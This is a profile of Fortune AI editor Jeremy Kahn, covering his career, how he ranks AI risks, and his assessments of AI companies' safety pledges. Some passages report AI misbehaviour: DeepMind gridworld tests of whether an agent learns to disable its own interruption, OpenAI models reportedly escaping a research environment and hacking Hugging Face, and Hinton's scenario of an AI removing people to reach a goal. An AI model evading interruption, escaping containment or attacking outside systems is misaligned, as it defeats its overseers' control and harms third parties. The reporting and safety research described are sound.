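# Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, and his public views on AI risk

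## Jeremy Kahn's career and his role at Fortune

Jeremy Kahn is a journalist who leads AI coverage at the US business magazine Fortune. He is the lead author of its AI newsletter, Eye on AI, and wrote the book *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future* (2024). Kahn argues that AI could do a great deal of good in medicine and education, but that people who rely on it too heavily may lose some of their ability to think, write and get along with one another. He wants governments to regulate AI. In 2026 columns such as *Fable and Mythos are back*, he criticised the US government for restricting powerful models without setting transparent rules for their release.

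Much of this concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Existential risk is the danger that AI kills all of humanity or permanently disempowers it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. It could lead to an existential catastrophe, but it could also be minor and local. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that a company is not legally required to keep. For example, OpenAI pledged computing power for safety research, and Kahn reported in 2024 that it had not kept that pledge.

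### From Fortune to Bloomberg

Kahn's first job in journalism was at Fortune's New York office, where he stayed from 1997 until 2004, according to Fortune's author page, *Jeremy Kahn*. He was then managing editor of The New Republic, an American magazine of politics and culture, before reporting from New Delhi from 2007 to 2011. MWC Barcelona's *Jeremy Kahn*, a speaker biography from the mobile-phone industry's trade show, also lists reporting from elsewhere in South Asia and from Iraq, Venezuela and the Ivory Coast. He has degrees from the University of Pennsylvania and the London School of Economics.

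He then spent eight years at Bloomberg, as a technology reporter and as a senior writer for the magazine Bloomberg Markets. He covered finance and economics as well as technology, and seems to have begun writing regularly about AI there. By the end of 2017 he was writing from London about how to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

*DeepMind has simple tests that might prevent Elon Musk's AI apocalypse* (Kahn, 2017) describes a set of tests from DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI company. The researchers put learning programs into a "gridworld", a two-dimensional game made of coloured squares, and checked nine safety features. In one test, the program travels down a corridor to a goal. A pink tile in the corridor halts it half of the time, and a purple button elsewhere disables the tile. The researchers watch whether the program learns to use the button, which would mean it had learned to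 keep people from interrupting it. In another test, the program has to push bricks out of its way. It cannot pull them, so a careless push may leave a brick stuck for good, which the researchers treat as a simple case of irreversible side effects.

Two DeepMind programs that had mastered Atari video games failed many of these tests. Jan Leike, the lead researcher, told Kahn that the programs' designers didn't have such problems in mind. He also warned that a program could pass the tests in such a simple world and still be unsafe in the real one. Kahn's other source on safety was Dario Amodei, then head of safety research at OpenAI, who thought human coaching might make AI systems safer in complex environments. Both men matter to Kahn's later work because Amodei now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Leike went on to co-lead the OpenAI team that was supposed to get the computing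 power.

In August 2018 Kahn wrote an article, which the Los Angeles Times (2018) also ran, about a proposal to make driverless cars safer for pedestrians. An Uber test car had killed a woman in Arizona that March as she walked a bicycle across a street at night. Federal regulators had found in a preliminary report that the car's sensors detected her but its software dismissed the reading as a probable false alarm. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and an investor in the industry, proposed that pedestrians behave more predictably, above all by using crosswalks, where road markings and lights make it easier for the software to identify people.

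Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". Ng answered that people had also learned not to stand in front of trains. The historian Peter Norton told Kahn that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because carmakers lobbied for it in the early 1920s, which gave Ng's idea a precedent, though not a very flattering one. Uber and Waymo, Google's driverless-car spinoff, both said they meant to build cars that could handle people as they are. Streetsblog USA's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"* (2018) credited the reporting to Kahn and went much further than he had, accusing the companies of trying to shift the blame for crashes onto the people their cars hit.

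In December 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek published Kahn's *Artificial Intelligence Has Some Explaining to Do*, an article about software whose decisions cannot be explained. The magazine's Middle East edition ran it under his name the next month. The problem he described was both commercial and legal. An IBM survey of 5,000 businesses found that 82 percent wanted to use AI, but two-thirds of those were reluctant to go ahead, and the largest obstacle was that they could not see how the software reached its conclusions. American insurers must be able to explain why they refused someone coverage, and European data-protection rules give people a right to human review of a decision that an algorithm makes about them.

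Software vendors had responded with tools that list the three to five factors that weighed most in a decision. Mikhail Parakhin, chief technology officer of the Russian internet company Yandex, said that fully explainable models are generally less accurate and that many of the tools offer only "fake psychological peace of mind". Kahn contrasted this with the work of DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which had split the diagnosis of eye disease between two algorithms. One marks the suspicious areas of a scan and the other makes a diagnosis from those marks, so a doctor can see what the diagnosis is based on. A DeepMind researcher told Kahn that the method suits only problems where people already know enough about the reasoning to train a system on it.

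Kahn mostly keeps his own opinion out of these articles. He comes closest to taking a position in the first sentence of the gridworld piece, where he tells readers that they need not share Elon Musk's apocalyptic fears to worry about algorithms doing harm by accident. That sentence is little evidence of his broader views, but it shows that in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, he took the ordinary failures of AI seriously and was willing to write about more extreme ones.

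### The job since 2019

Kahn rejoined Fortune in 2019, at first as a senior writer. World Media Group's biography *Jeremy Kahn* still describes him in that job, based in the London office and covering mainly AI and quantum computing, and occasionally finance. He was writing Eye on AI by September 2019 and shared at least one issue that month with his colleague Jonathan Vanian. In January 2020 the magazine ran his long article on the big technology companies' attempts to build human-level AI.

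He still covered subjects other than AI. In March 2020 he wrote about Britain's coronavirus plan, the Federal Reserve's intervention in credit markets and the troubles of online grocers. An issue of the newsletter from that February was headlined "The problem with the EU's A.I. strategy", so he was apparently already using it to judge policy.

As AI editor, Kahn now leads a small team that covers AI worldwide, and he still writes for the magazine and the website. He also co-chairs Brainstorm AI, Fortune's conference series. In July 2026 Fortune launched a weekly video podcast, Fortune AI Weekly, which Kahn hosts with the reporter Beatrice Nolan. The first episode, *Anthropic's Fable is back. But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (2026), covered the export restrictions that the US government had placed on Anthropic's Fable model and then lifted. Kahn had published a column on the same subject,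 under nearly the same headline, five days earlier. Later episodes have covered OpenAI's mathematical proofs, a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI, and Europe's lag behind the United States. Nolan and another colleague, Emily Forlini, hosted the 10 August episode without him.

All of this work is for a business readership. On its *Eye on AI* page, Fortune describes the newsletter's subject as how AI is transforming business, and lists the wider economy and society last. Safety and regulation are only part of what Kahn writes about. The thirteen articles Fortune lists for him from 16 June to 21 July 2026 include two start-up funding announcements, one of them from a vintage clothing wholesaler, a report on warehouse robots, and a column on how the freight company C.H. Robinson profited from AI.

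### Where Kahn gives his own opinion

Kahn gives his own opinions mainly in the newsletter essays that carry his byline. In a typical column, on 2 July 2026, he reported that Washington had lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos, two Anthropic models, and complained that the government still had no transparent rules for the next release. Two weeks earlier he had argued that the government was already running a licensing regime for frontier AI, in which companies need official permission to release a model, but did not want to admit it. On 7 July he wrote that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, was wrong about the threat that Anthropic and OpenAI pose to most large businesses.

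Kahn's news reports relay other people's claims. On 10 July 2026, he and Forlini reported a British agency's finding that OpenAI's latest model probably had security weaknesses like the one that had led to the controls on Fable. Kahn's byline shows only that he thought the finding worth reporting. Similarly, his 18 June report on Google DeepMind's plan to protect itself from its own AI agents if they go rogue does not show how likely he thinks such a loss of control is.

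His magazine features fall somewhere in between. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) opens with technology executives, including Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe, declaring that the world had entered the singularity. This is a hypothetical point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Kahn traces the term to a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, then looks for evidence in Stripe's business. New sign-ups had risen 50 percent in a year, and the number of companies incorporating through one of Stripe's services had more than doubled.

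Kahn writes that whether this is the singularity "may be a matter of interpretation", but that the acceleration of change is beyond dispute. He does not endorse Altman's prediction that it will be "hugely positive". His tone is more uneasy, and at one point he writes of "an unnerving sense of vertigo" around the race to build AI.

Fortune's section labels do little to separate Kahn's opinions from his reporting. Of the thirteen articles in the summer list, five appear under "Newsletters" and five under "AI". The "Newsletters" group includes the C.H. Robinson piece, which is largely a business story, while the "AI" group includes an article about whether a proposal for an industry-run regulator is any good. Headlines are also weak evidence, because at many publications an editor writes them, and the column of 2 July has appeared under more than one. It is safer to check whether Kahn asserts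 a claim himself or attributes it to someone else.

Kahn sets out his views at length in *Mastering AI*, and he has repeated or extended some of them in interviews. In Audioboom's *Fortune AI Editor Jeremy Kahn on How AI Is Rewiring Our Lives*, from September 2025, he discussed overreliance on AI, jobs and regulation with Lloyd Minor, the dean of Stanford's medical school. In Masters of Scale's *AI Roundup* he talked about Anthropic and layoffs. His statements on such programmes count as his own views, but the episode summaries that hosts post are in the hosts' words, and Fortune AI Weekly has more than one presenter, so a view expressed there may not be his.

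### Who else writes Eye on AI

The Eye on AI newsletter now comes out twice a week, and people other than Kahn write most issues. Older biographies describe it as a weekly newsletter that he writes. Of the thirteen issues that Fortune lists between 28 April and 9 June 2026, Kahn wrote five, Nolan four and Sharon Goldman four. Sage Lazzaro has also written for it.

The writers do not divide the issues by subject, so a reader cannot assume that those on regulation are Kahn's. In May 2026 Kahn wrote the one on Washington's new interest in regulating AI. In June Nolan wrote about proposals to give Americans a public stake in AI companies. *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026), published in September, covered the split among technology leaders over who should regulate advanced AI. Because that subject is close to Kahn's main interests, a careless reader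 could easily credit the piece to him. Fortune also publishes commentary on AI by outside contributors, who speak for neither Kahn nor the magazine.

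## Which AI dangers Kahn puts first

In 2024 Kahn worried most that people would let AI do their thinking for them. On 9 July, the day his book *Mastering AI* came out in the United States, he listed AI's dangers in his newsletter, in *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (Kahn, 2024). He began with dependence on AI software, which could weaken memory, critical thinking and writing, and with chatbots, which could make it harder to form human relationships. He then listed lower wages, concentrated corporate power and greater inequality, and after those fraud, cybercrime and misinformation, damage to trust and democracy, and worse tension between the United States and China.

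He wrote that existing AI already posed all of these risks. He treated extinction separately, as a "remote—but not completely nonexistent" chance that a superintelligent system would threaten humanity. He thought it wise to put some effort into removing that risk, as long as this didn't crowd out work on the more immediate ones.

In *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI's Impact on Our Future*, a summary he wrote for a book club, Kahn says that the biggest risk is to "our own intelligence", by which he means social as well as intellectual skill. In the introduction to *Mastering AI* (2024), he makes the narrower claim that the threat to our minds is the main danger among those that get too little attention. The book's chapters move from the individual mind to relationships, work, culture, democracy, war and finally extinction, though the order of a list is weak evidence of a ranking.

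### The case for worrying about minds

Kahn starts from the idea, which he credits to the sociologist Daniel Bell and the anthropologist Jack Goody, that tools for producing and spreading knowledge change how their users think. People who grew up with satellite navigation are worse at finding their way than older adults, and people remember less when they can look things up on Google. He also cites the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen, who found that people who solved problems with help from software never developed good strategies of their own. Kahn expects AI to weaken people's ability to analyze and argue in the same way.

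He is especially worried about writing. In *The Risks of Too Much AI*, an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast interview, he said that people often find the holes in an argument only when they write it out at length, so someone who hands a chatbot a few bullet points skips that thinking. One of the hosts, Shervin Khodabandeh of the consulting firm BCG, described an experiment that partly supports him. Consultants who used ChatGPT did better at generating ideas but relied on it too much in business strategy, where it reinforced wrong answers. The experiment shows that people trust the software when they shouldn't, but not that their own abilities decline afterwards. Kahn bases that claim mostly on the comparison with older software.

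His argument about social skills is even more speculative. A chatbot has no needs and rarely objects to anything, so he fears that people will come to prefer it to human company. In Masters of Scale's *Debunking AI myths*, he described users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt bereaved when the company switched off its erotic role play. He also conceded that chatbots seem to help lonely people when the alternative is nobody. He knew of no controlled study comparing chatbots with human friends, and he worried most that people who already have friends would neglect them for chatbots.

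Kahn hasn't always given the same answer about what worries him most. In the same interview he named three other risks: businesses paying to influence what chatbots tell people, political disinformation, and the persuasive power of chatbots in politics. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), he called the spread of AI in warfare "truly terrifying" and one of his greatest concerns. His answers may differ because interviewers ask about different things, but the threat to thinking is clearly one of several risks he puts near the top.

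Kahn explained his worry about war on a podcast by the data company Alation in autumn 2024. If autonomous weapons replace soldiers at the front, he argued, destroying them may do little to make an enemy give up. An army then has reason to strike the factories that build the weapons, the places where engineers train the models, and the political leadership. AI could therefore push countries towards total war, in which whole societies become targets.

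Kahn was much calmer about jobs. In an interview Fortune filmed for the book's launch, he called mass unemployment "a complete red herring". He reasoned that demand for accountants, lawyers and doctors exceeds supply, so AI would mostly let them serve more people and let workers with less training take on some of their tasks. He was worried about how the gains would be shared. He sounded less certain in his September 2025 interview with Lloyd Minor on The Minor Consult. Companies were hiring fewer junior programmers, and he did not know whether new small businesses would make up for the jobs that AI made unnecessary.

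### What "remote" rested on

Kahn gave his fullest spoken answer on extinction at the end of the Fortune interview, when an audience member asked how to keep machines from becoming smarter than people. He said that superintelligence was "a ways off", that AI as smart as one person might arrive within a decade, and that he was optimistic about finding ways to control such systems. But he also said that nobody should build a superintelligence before someone works out how to control it, and that regulators should be able to limit what companies build. This amounts to a conditional ban, which is a stronger position than the column's call for "some effort".

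Kahn told Alation why he expected human-level AI to take a long time. He said AI models needed far more examples than a person does to learn a subject, and he saw no fix coming soon. He compared human-level AI to self-driving cars, which have arrived through small improvements in driver assistance. He also did not expect an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself at an accelerating rate. He said the book covered about the next five years.

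Kahn seems to have called the risk "remote" largely because of timing. He thought people had time to prepare for a superintelligence, while the other harms had already begun. He didn't argue that a superintelligence would be safe.

### The remedies, and what reviewers made of them

Kahn told Masters of Scale that most of AI's near-term harms come from taking people out of the loop. His four main remedies are all ways of keeping people involved.

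Kahn thinks it is most important that human judgement and empathy stay central to high-consequence decisions in policing, the military, lending and welfare. He believes empathy comes from lived experience, which software can imitate but doesn't have. Appointing a person to watch the machine isn't enough, because people tend to trust the computer over their own senses and are slow to react when it fails. Kahn told MIT Sloan Management Review that NASA could keep people alert only by introducing faults at random, and he suggests that companies run similar drills.

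He also wants businesses to treat AI as a complement to workers. He gave Alation the example of the American shortage of accountants. With a specialised AI assistant, someone with a two-year bookkeeping degree might take on some of the work that public companies need done. To guard against the loss of skills, Kahn recommends that the person write the first draft and the AI criticise it, which is the reverse of what most people do with a chatbot.

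The third remedy is to change the benchmarks. Developers usually test AI against people, which encourages everyone to think of it as a replacement. Kahn would rather measure how well people perform with it. An AI model may pass the accountancy exam, for instance, without helping accountants detect fraud. He made the same complaint about medicine, where American regulators often approve AI tools based on historical data, without proof that the tools improve patients' outcomes.

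The last is a targeted robot tax on companies that deploy automation and lay off many workers while their profits grow. A failing business that cuts jobs to survive would be exempt. Some economists had suggested taxing the competitive advantage of machines over people, but Kahn thought tax officials would struggle to calculate that advantage. Under his version, officials wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the layoffs.

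Satyen Sangani, Alation's chief executive, was not convinced by Kahn's robot tax. He recalled an American law that made food companies label products containing sesame. Many companies responded by adding sesame flour to everything, which was easier than cleaning their production lines. A robot tax might have similarly perverse effects. It also would not apply to companies that shrink their workforce by hiring fewer people rather than laying anyone off, as Kahn himself described among programmers in 2025.

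Reviewers liked the book's even-handed tone more than its proposals. The reviewer of *Mastering AI* (2024) for Publishers Weekly called Kahn "levelheaded" and highlighted his argument that software for predicting crime must compensate for the racial bias in its data. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews also found him fair-minded, but thought the book weak on how anyone would devise and carry out its solutions, and considered his hope for a social consensus on limiting AI "more hopeful than realistic". The robot tax partly supports this criticism, since Kahn had thought about how to administer it but had less to say about how companies would respond. Neither reviewer discussed the risk of extinction.

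### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn (2026) reported on 18 August, in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, that OpenAI had then paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. The company was adding test environments that are harder to escape and closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It said it was also adding these controls because Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety rules.

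This was a small-scale loss of control. The models did something to a company outside the experiment that their developers had not intended, though OpenAI was still able to halt training and tighten its controls. In 2024, Kahn put other dangers first mainly because existing technology already posed them. By that reasoning, loss of control should now be grouped with fraud and misinformation.

Extinction would take a system that people could not stop, and the incident doesn't show that one exists or soon will. But it counts against Kahn's optimism about control, because a leading company failed to contain models far weaker than the superintelligence he had in mind. The risk may still be "remote", but that claim needs a better defence than it did in 2024.

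### Those who put extinction first

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that they were racing to build a self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

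The argument holds even if nobody builds a malicious machine. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, that a system might aim to get people out of the way as a step towards some other goal. If companies are racing to build such systems and don't know how to control them, a 10 percent risk is plausible. If the risk is anywhere near that high, it outweighs everything else on Kahn's list, because humanity can't recover from extinction.

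The number is the weak point because it is Hubinger's personal estimate, not a measurement, however many people see it or agree with it. More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. But Lichtenberg points out that a claim can spread simply because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true.

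Kahn and Coxon rank the dangers differently, but both object to building a superintelligence that nobody can control. They disagree about how likely and how close that danger is. It is strange to call a 10 percent chance "remote", and Kahn's 2024 position depended on having time that Coxon and Hubinger don't think we have.

### Those who think the fear is a distraction

The science writer Philip Ball rejects the terms of the debate in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry imposed the extinction story, drawing on old tales of intelligent machines and the myth of the Silicon Valley genius, and that journalists then assume the technology's makers know best. He is right that skill at building AI doesn't make someone an authority on the fate of humanity. But a story that serves a company's interests can still be true, and the attack on Hugging Face did happen.

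Kahn took the industry's question much more seriously. He interviewed the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for his book and named its chapter on extinction after Sam Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us". Ball would probably see this as an example of the habit he objects to.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, is closer to Kahn. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe the advocates will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, puts first the danger that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another. In 2024, Kahn made nearly the same point as Albergotti when he asked that extinction not crowd out nearer problems. Kahn and Albergotti now seem to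 differ on why the public is afraid. Albergotti blames blind belief, whereas Kahn thinks events had a lot to do with it.

In his column of 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned, Kahn (2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*) writes that existential risk had been part of the AI debate for decades but had not taken hold in the public mind as climate change and nuclear war have. He thinks the Hugging Face incident, other "rogue AI" episodes and people's own experience with AI agents made it possible to discuss loss of control. He presents this as a summary of his colleague Lichtenberg's article, but Lichtenberg gives far more space to public anger about data centres, so the emphasis on incidents looks like Kahn's own.

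The column also contains some evidence against the distraction argument. By Kahn's account, when politicians discussed AI regulation at all before September, they talked about jobs, education, mental health, discrimination and electricity bills, and most efforts had stalled. The extinction warnings revived those efforts. New laws may not protect anyone's wages or ability to write, but in this case fear of extinction doesn't seem to have displaced a successful campaign against the nearer harms.

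### Has Kahn changed his ranking?

In September 2025, when asked on The Minor Consult for the biggest threats, Kahn again named the loss of writing, critical thinking and social skills. His afterword for the paperback of his book covered China's rapid progress and models that reason step by step. He also compared AI to nuclear technology, which could have destroyed the world, and took some comfort that "we haven't killed ourselves all yet".

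Kahn's view of the pace of change has clearly shifted since then. In his singularity feature of November 2026, he notes that Anthropic's Jack Clark had told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity began that year, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". Kahn cites, among other evidence that change is accelerating, the 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October. An unreleased model generated all of them, and they addressed more than 370 outstanding problems. He also reports that Musk and Altman see merging with computers as humanity's only hope of controlling superintelligent machines, a much less optimistic view of control than his own in 2024.

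Kahn's case for calling extinction remote relied on a long wait, so it is weaker if AI is advancing this fast. He may have concluded this himself. In August he suggested that the rules for frontier AI should perhaps be as strict as those for nuclear material, and he doubted that military models should be exempt. But strict rules make sense even for an unlikely catastrophe, and his September account of extinction fears going mainstream mainly describes other people's opinions. It is unclear from these texts whether he would still put extinction last.

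Kahn still has his older worry. He opened the August newsletter that reported OpenAI's training pause by describing three weeks of camping, kayaking and dinners with his family. He wrote that the holiday had reminded him of all the ways AI had not transformed society and, he hoped, never would.

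## How Kahn judges AI companies' safety promises

The companies that build advanced AI do much of the work on controlling it, and until recently little besides their own promises obliged them to. Kahn asks what such a promise commits the company to, whether the company has kept it, and what the company gains by making it. He asked these questions about Meta in 2023, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026, and OpenAI fared worst.

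### Meta's White House pledge

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that seven AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. Four days later, Kahn (2023) argued in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge* that the commitments would change little. They applied only to models more powerful than those already public, so they did nothing to stop people from writing malware with GPT-4 or Claude 2. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, such as publishing their systems' limitations. If a company broke a commitment, the government could do little except shame it.

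Kahn was right about the commitments' scope. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, quote the official definition of the models covered as "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Kahn also complained that the companies had promised testing by independent experts without saying who would choose them or what they would test. The Associated Press had pointed out much the same gap on the day of the announcement, in a report PBS published as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023).

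Kahn was most interested in the promise about model weights, the numbers that determine what a trained model does. Anyone with the weights can run a copy of the model. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks.

This was an odd promise for Meta, which had deliberately published the weights of LLaMA 2. The weights of its first LLaMA model had leaked earlier, allegedly through a research partner, and Kahn thought another leak like that would clearly break the pledge. He asked Meta how releasing LLaMA 2 fitted with the pledge it had just signed. A spokesperson answered that open access spreads the benefits of AI and lets outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and that Meta had tested LLaMA 2 on the prompts that its own experts and some outside partners considered most dangerous.

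Kahn complained that Meta could keep its promise without changing anything, because it could go on publishing weights and say that it had considered the risks. He did not accuse Meta of breaking the promise. Meta's guardrails would not help much, because anyone with the weights can adjust them to remove the guardrails.

He also wrote that there is "no way to guarantee" the safety of open-source AI. The same is true of closed models, since users find ways around their guardrails too. The stronger argument against open models is that a company can repair or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Meta has since become less committed to openness. The Next Web (2026) reported that by June 2026 Meta had shipped a flagship model "behind closed doors" and the US government was inviting it to submit its models for review.

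### The computing power OpenAI promised

In the same month as the White House pledge, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

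Less than a year later, both men resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported on 21 May that the company had never delivered that share. Half a dozen sources, whom he described only as familiar with the team's work, said the team repeatedly asked for more graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. They said OpenAI's leaders refused these requests, even though the team's total computing budget never came close to 20 percent.

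OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but the sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing capacity had delayed its more ambitious ideas.

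The promise was vaguer than it looked. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem, not to the team alone, and had written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so its wording doesn't quite support Kahn's treatment of it as a promise to the team. OpenAI could have told Kahn that other teams' work counted, or that it still had three years to deliver, but it said neither. The second answer would have been hard to believe, because OpenAI had just closed the team it called its "chief basic research bet".

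### What the anonymous sources can establish

Kahn's sources had good reason to hide their names. They said they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares in OpenAI. The company made departing employees sign an agreement that let it take back their shares if they criticised OpenAI or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Sam Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

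When six people agree about something they could observe at work, that is good evidence that it happened. But readers can't tell how many of them saw the budgets and how many heard about them from colleagues, or how much resentment over the team's closure affected their accounts. Their accounts are weaker evidence about motive, since OpenAI's leaders may never have meant to keep the promise or may have changed their minds about the research. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticisms with a post that, in Kahn's reading, emphasised testing models in development much more than theoretical work about future ones.

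Kahn printed a disagreement among his sources, which helps his credibility. Five said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and staff forced the board to take Altman back. Another said the problems had been there from the start. Leike also backed part of the story under his own name, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In another post he said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no figure.

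In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. According to Tech Brew's summary, it put the team's share of computing power at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The investigation, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss on the Lawfare podcast in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, drew on Sutskever's memos and on notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei left years before the pledge, so the figure can't have come from his notes. Some of The New Yorker's sources may also have spoken to Kahn, in which case the two reports are not fully independent. But the reports are consistent, and the second gives a rough size to a shortfall that Kahn could only call large.

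Even 1 or 2 percent would fit the most generous reading of the pledge, in which nearly all the computing power arrives in the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team in the first year.

Kahn wrote that the revelations "call into question how serious OpenAI ever was" about the promise, and whether anyone should trust its other public commitments. His evidence shows that outsiders can't rely on a promise without a timetable to check it against and figures from the company. But one broken promise doesn't prove bad faith, and OpenAI has since made some sacrifices for safety, such as pausing training in 2026.

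### Amodei's essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, Amodei warned that AI would "test who we are as a species". The next day, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) described the essay as both a heartfelt call to action and a "novella-length marketing message".

Kahn pointed out that Amodei had worried about catastrophic risks for years, and he did not mean that Amodei was insincere. But what Amodei thinks humanity needs is close to what Anthropic sells. Kahn noticed that Amodei's essay often presents Claude's "constitution", the written principles Anthropic uses to train the model, as a protection against dangers from bioterrorism to loss of control. The constitution is also one of the features that set Claude apart from its competitors.

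Kahn found Amodei's remedies more newsworthy than his warnings because the remedies were specific, while most of the warnings were old ones in starker language. Amodei wrote that rich people have a duty to help those who lose their livelihoods to AI, and that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He wanted AI companies to steer customers towards new lines of business and away from simply cutting staff. He suggested that in the long run companies might keep paying people whose work no longer had economic value. He also called for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and told billionaires that if they did not support a good version they would get one "designed by a mob".

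These remedies are all economic. Kahn left out most of Amodei's safety proposals, including his views on regulation. Some of the economic remedies are also voluntary commitments of the kind Kahn had learned to distrust. He reported the 80 percent pledge without asking when the founders would pay it or who would check that they had.

Kahn was more sceptical about Amodei's forecasts. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve (Fortune, 2025). Kahn judged that this had largely come true at Anthropic but not for code in general. Anthropic said that Claude had written almost all of Cowork, one of its new tools, while in most other businesses AI was writing about 20 to 40 percent of code, up from practically nothing three years earlier. Kahn concluded that Amodei was fallible but worth listening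 to.

The check is useful but slightly imprecise. Kahn gave no source for the 20 to 40 percent figure, and he remembered the forecast as six to nine months, which makes it look less premature than it was. He also wrote that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, but Amodei had written that it could be one or two years away and might also be "considerably further out".

The forecast probably did not come true on time, even at Anthropic. About seven months after the prediction, an outside researcher argued in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it had not. In *How Anthropic’s safety first approach won over big business*, Kahn (2025) tested the forecast against Anthropic's own study of 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude for about 60 percent of their work tasks, but more than half said they could fully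 delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They tended to hand over jobs that were dull or easy to check, or "where code quality isn't critical". Kahn called this "somewhat damning".

Anthropic replied that the sample was small and that the study had not treated writing code as a separate task, so the study could not be compared directly with the forecast. That is a fair point, because an engineer might let Claude draft nearly every line and still have to check all of them. Kahn credited the company for publishing results that seemed to contradict its chief executive. Yet in a magazine feature published the same day, he stated as fact that Claude drafts about 90 percent of Anthropic's code.

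By late January 2026, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei's first date was probably too early, but his twelve-month forecast came true at his own company.

### Does safety sell?

The companies' best reply to Kahn is that safety is good business, in which case outsiders need not depend on their goodwill. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a magazine feature, is largely about this argument and has a section headed "Safety leads to sales".

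Amodei told him that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses want. Research on making a model follow human intentions also makes it more dependable for business use. Guardrails that stop a user from extracting instructions for a bioweapon also make it harder to extract a company's secrets. Nick Johnston of Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Amodei added that companies that rely on advertising have a reason to make their products addictive, and that selling to businesses avoids that incentive.

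The sales figures are at least consistent with his account. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic reported $3.1 billion in revenue from businesses that build on its models, against $2.9 billion for its much larger rival OpenAI. But Kahn says only that safety is "part of the answer", and two customers he quotes don't mention it. Claude was also very good at writing code, which is why the design company Figma chose it for one of its products. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time it takes to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

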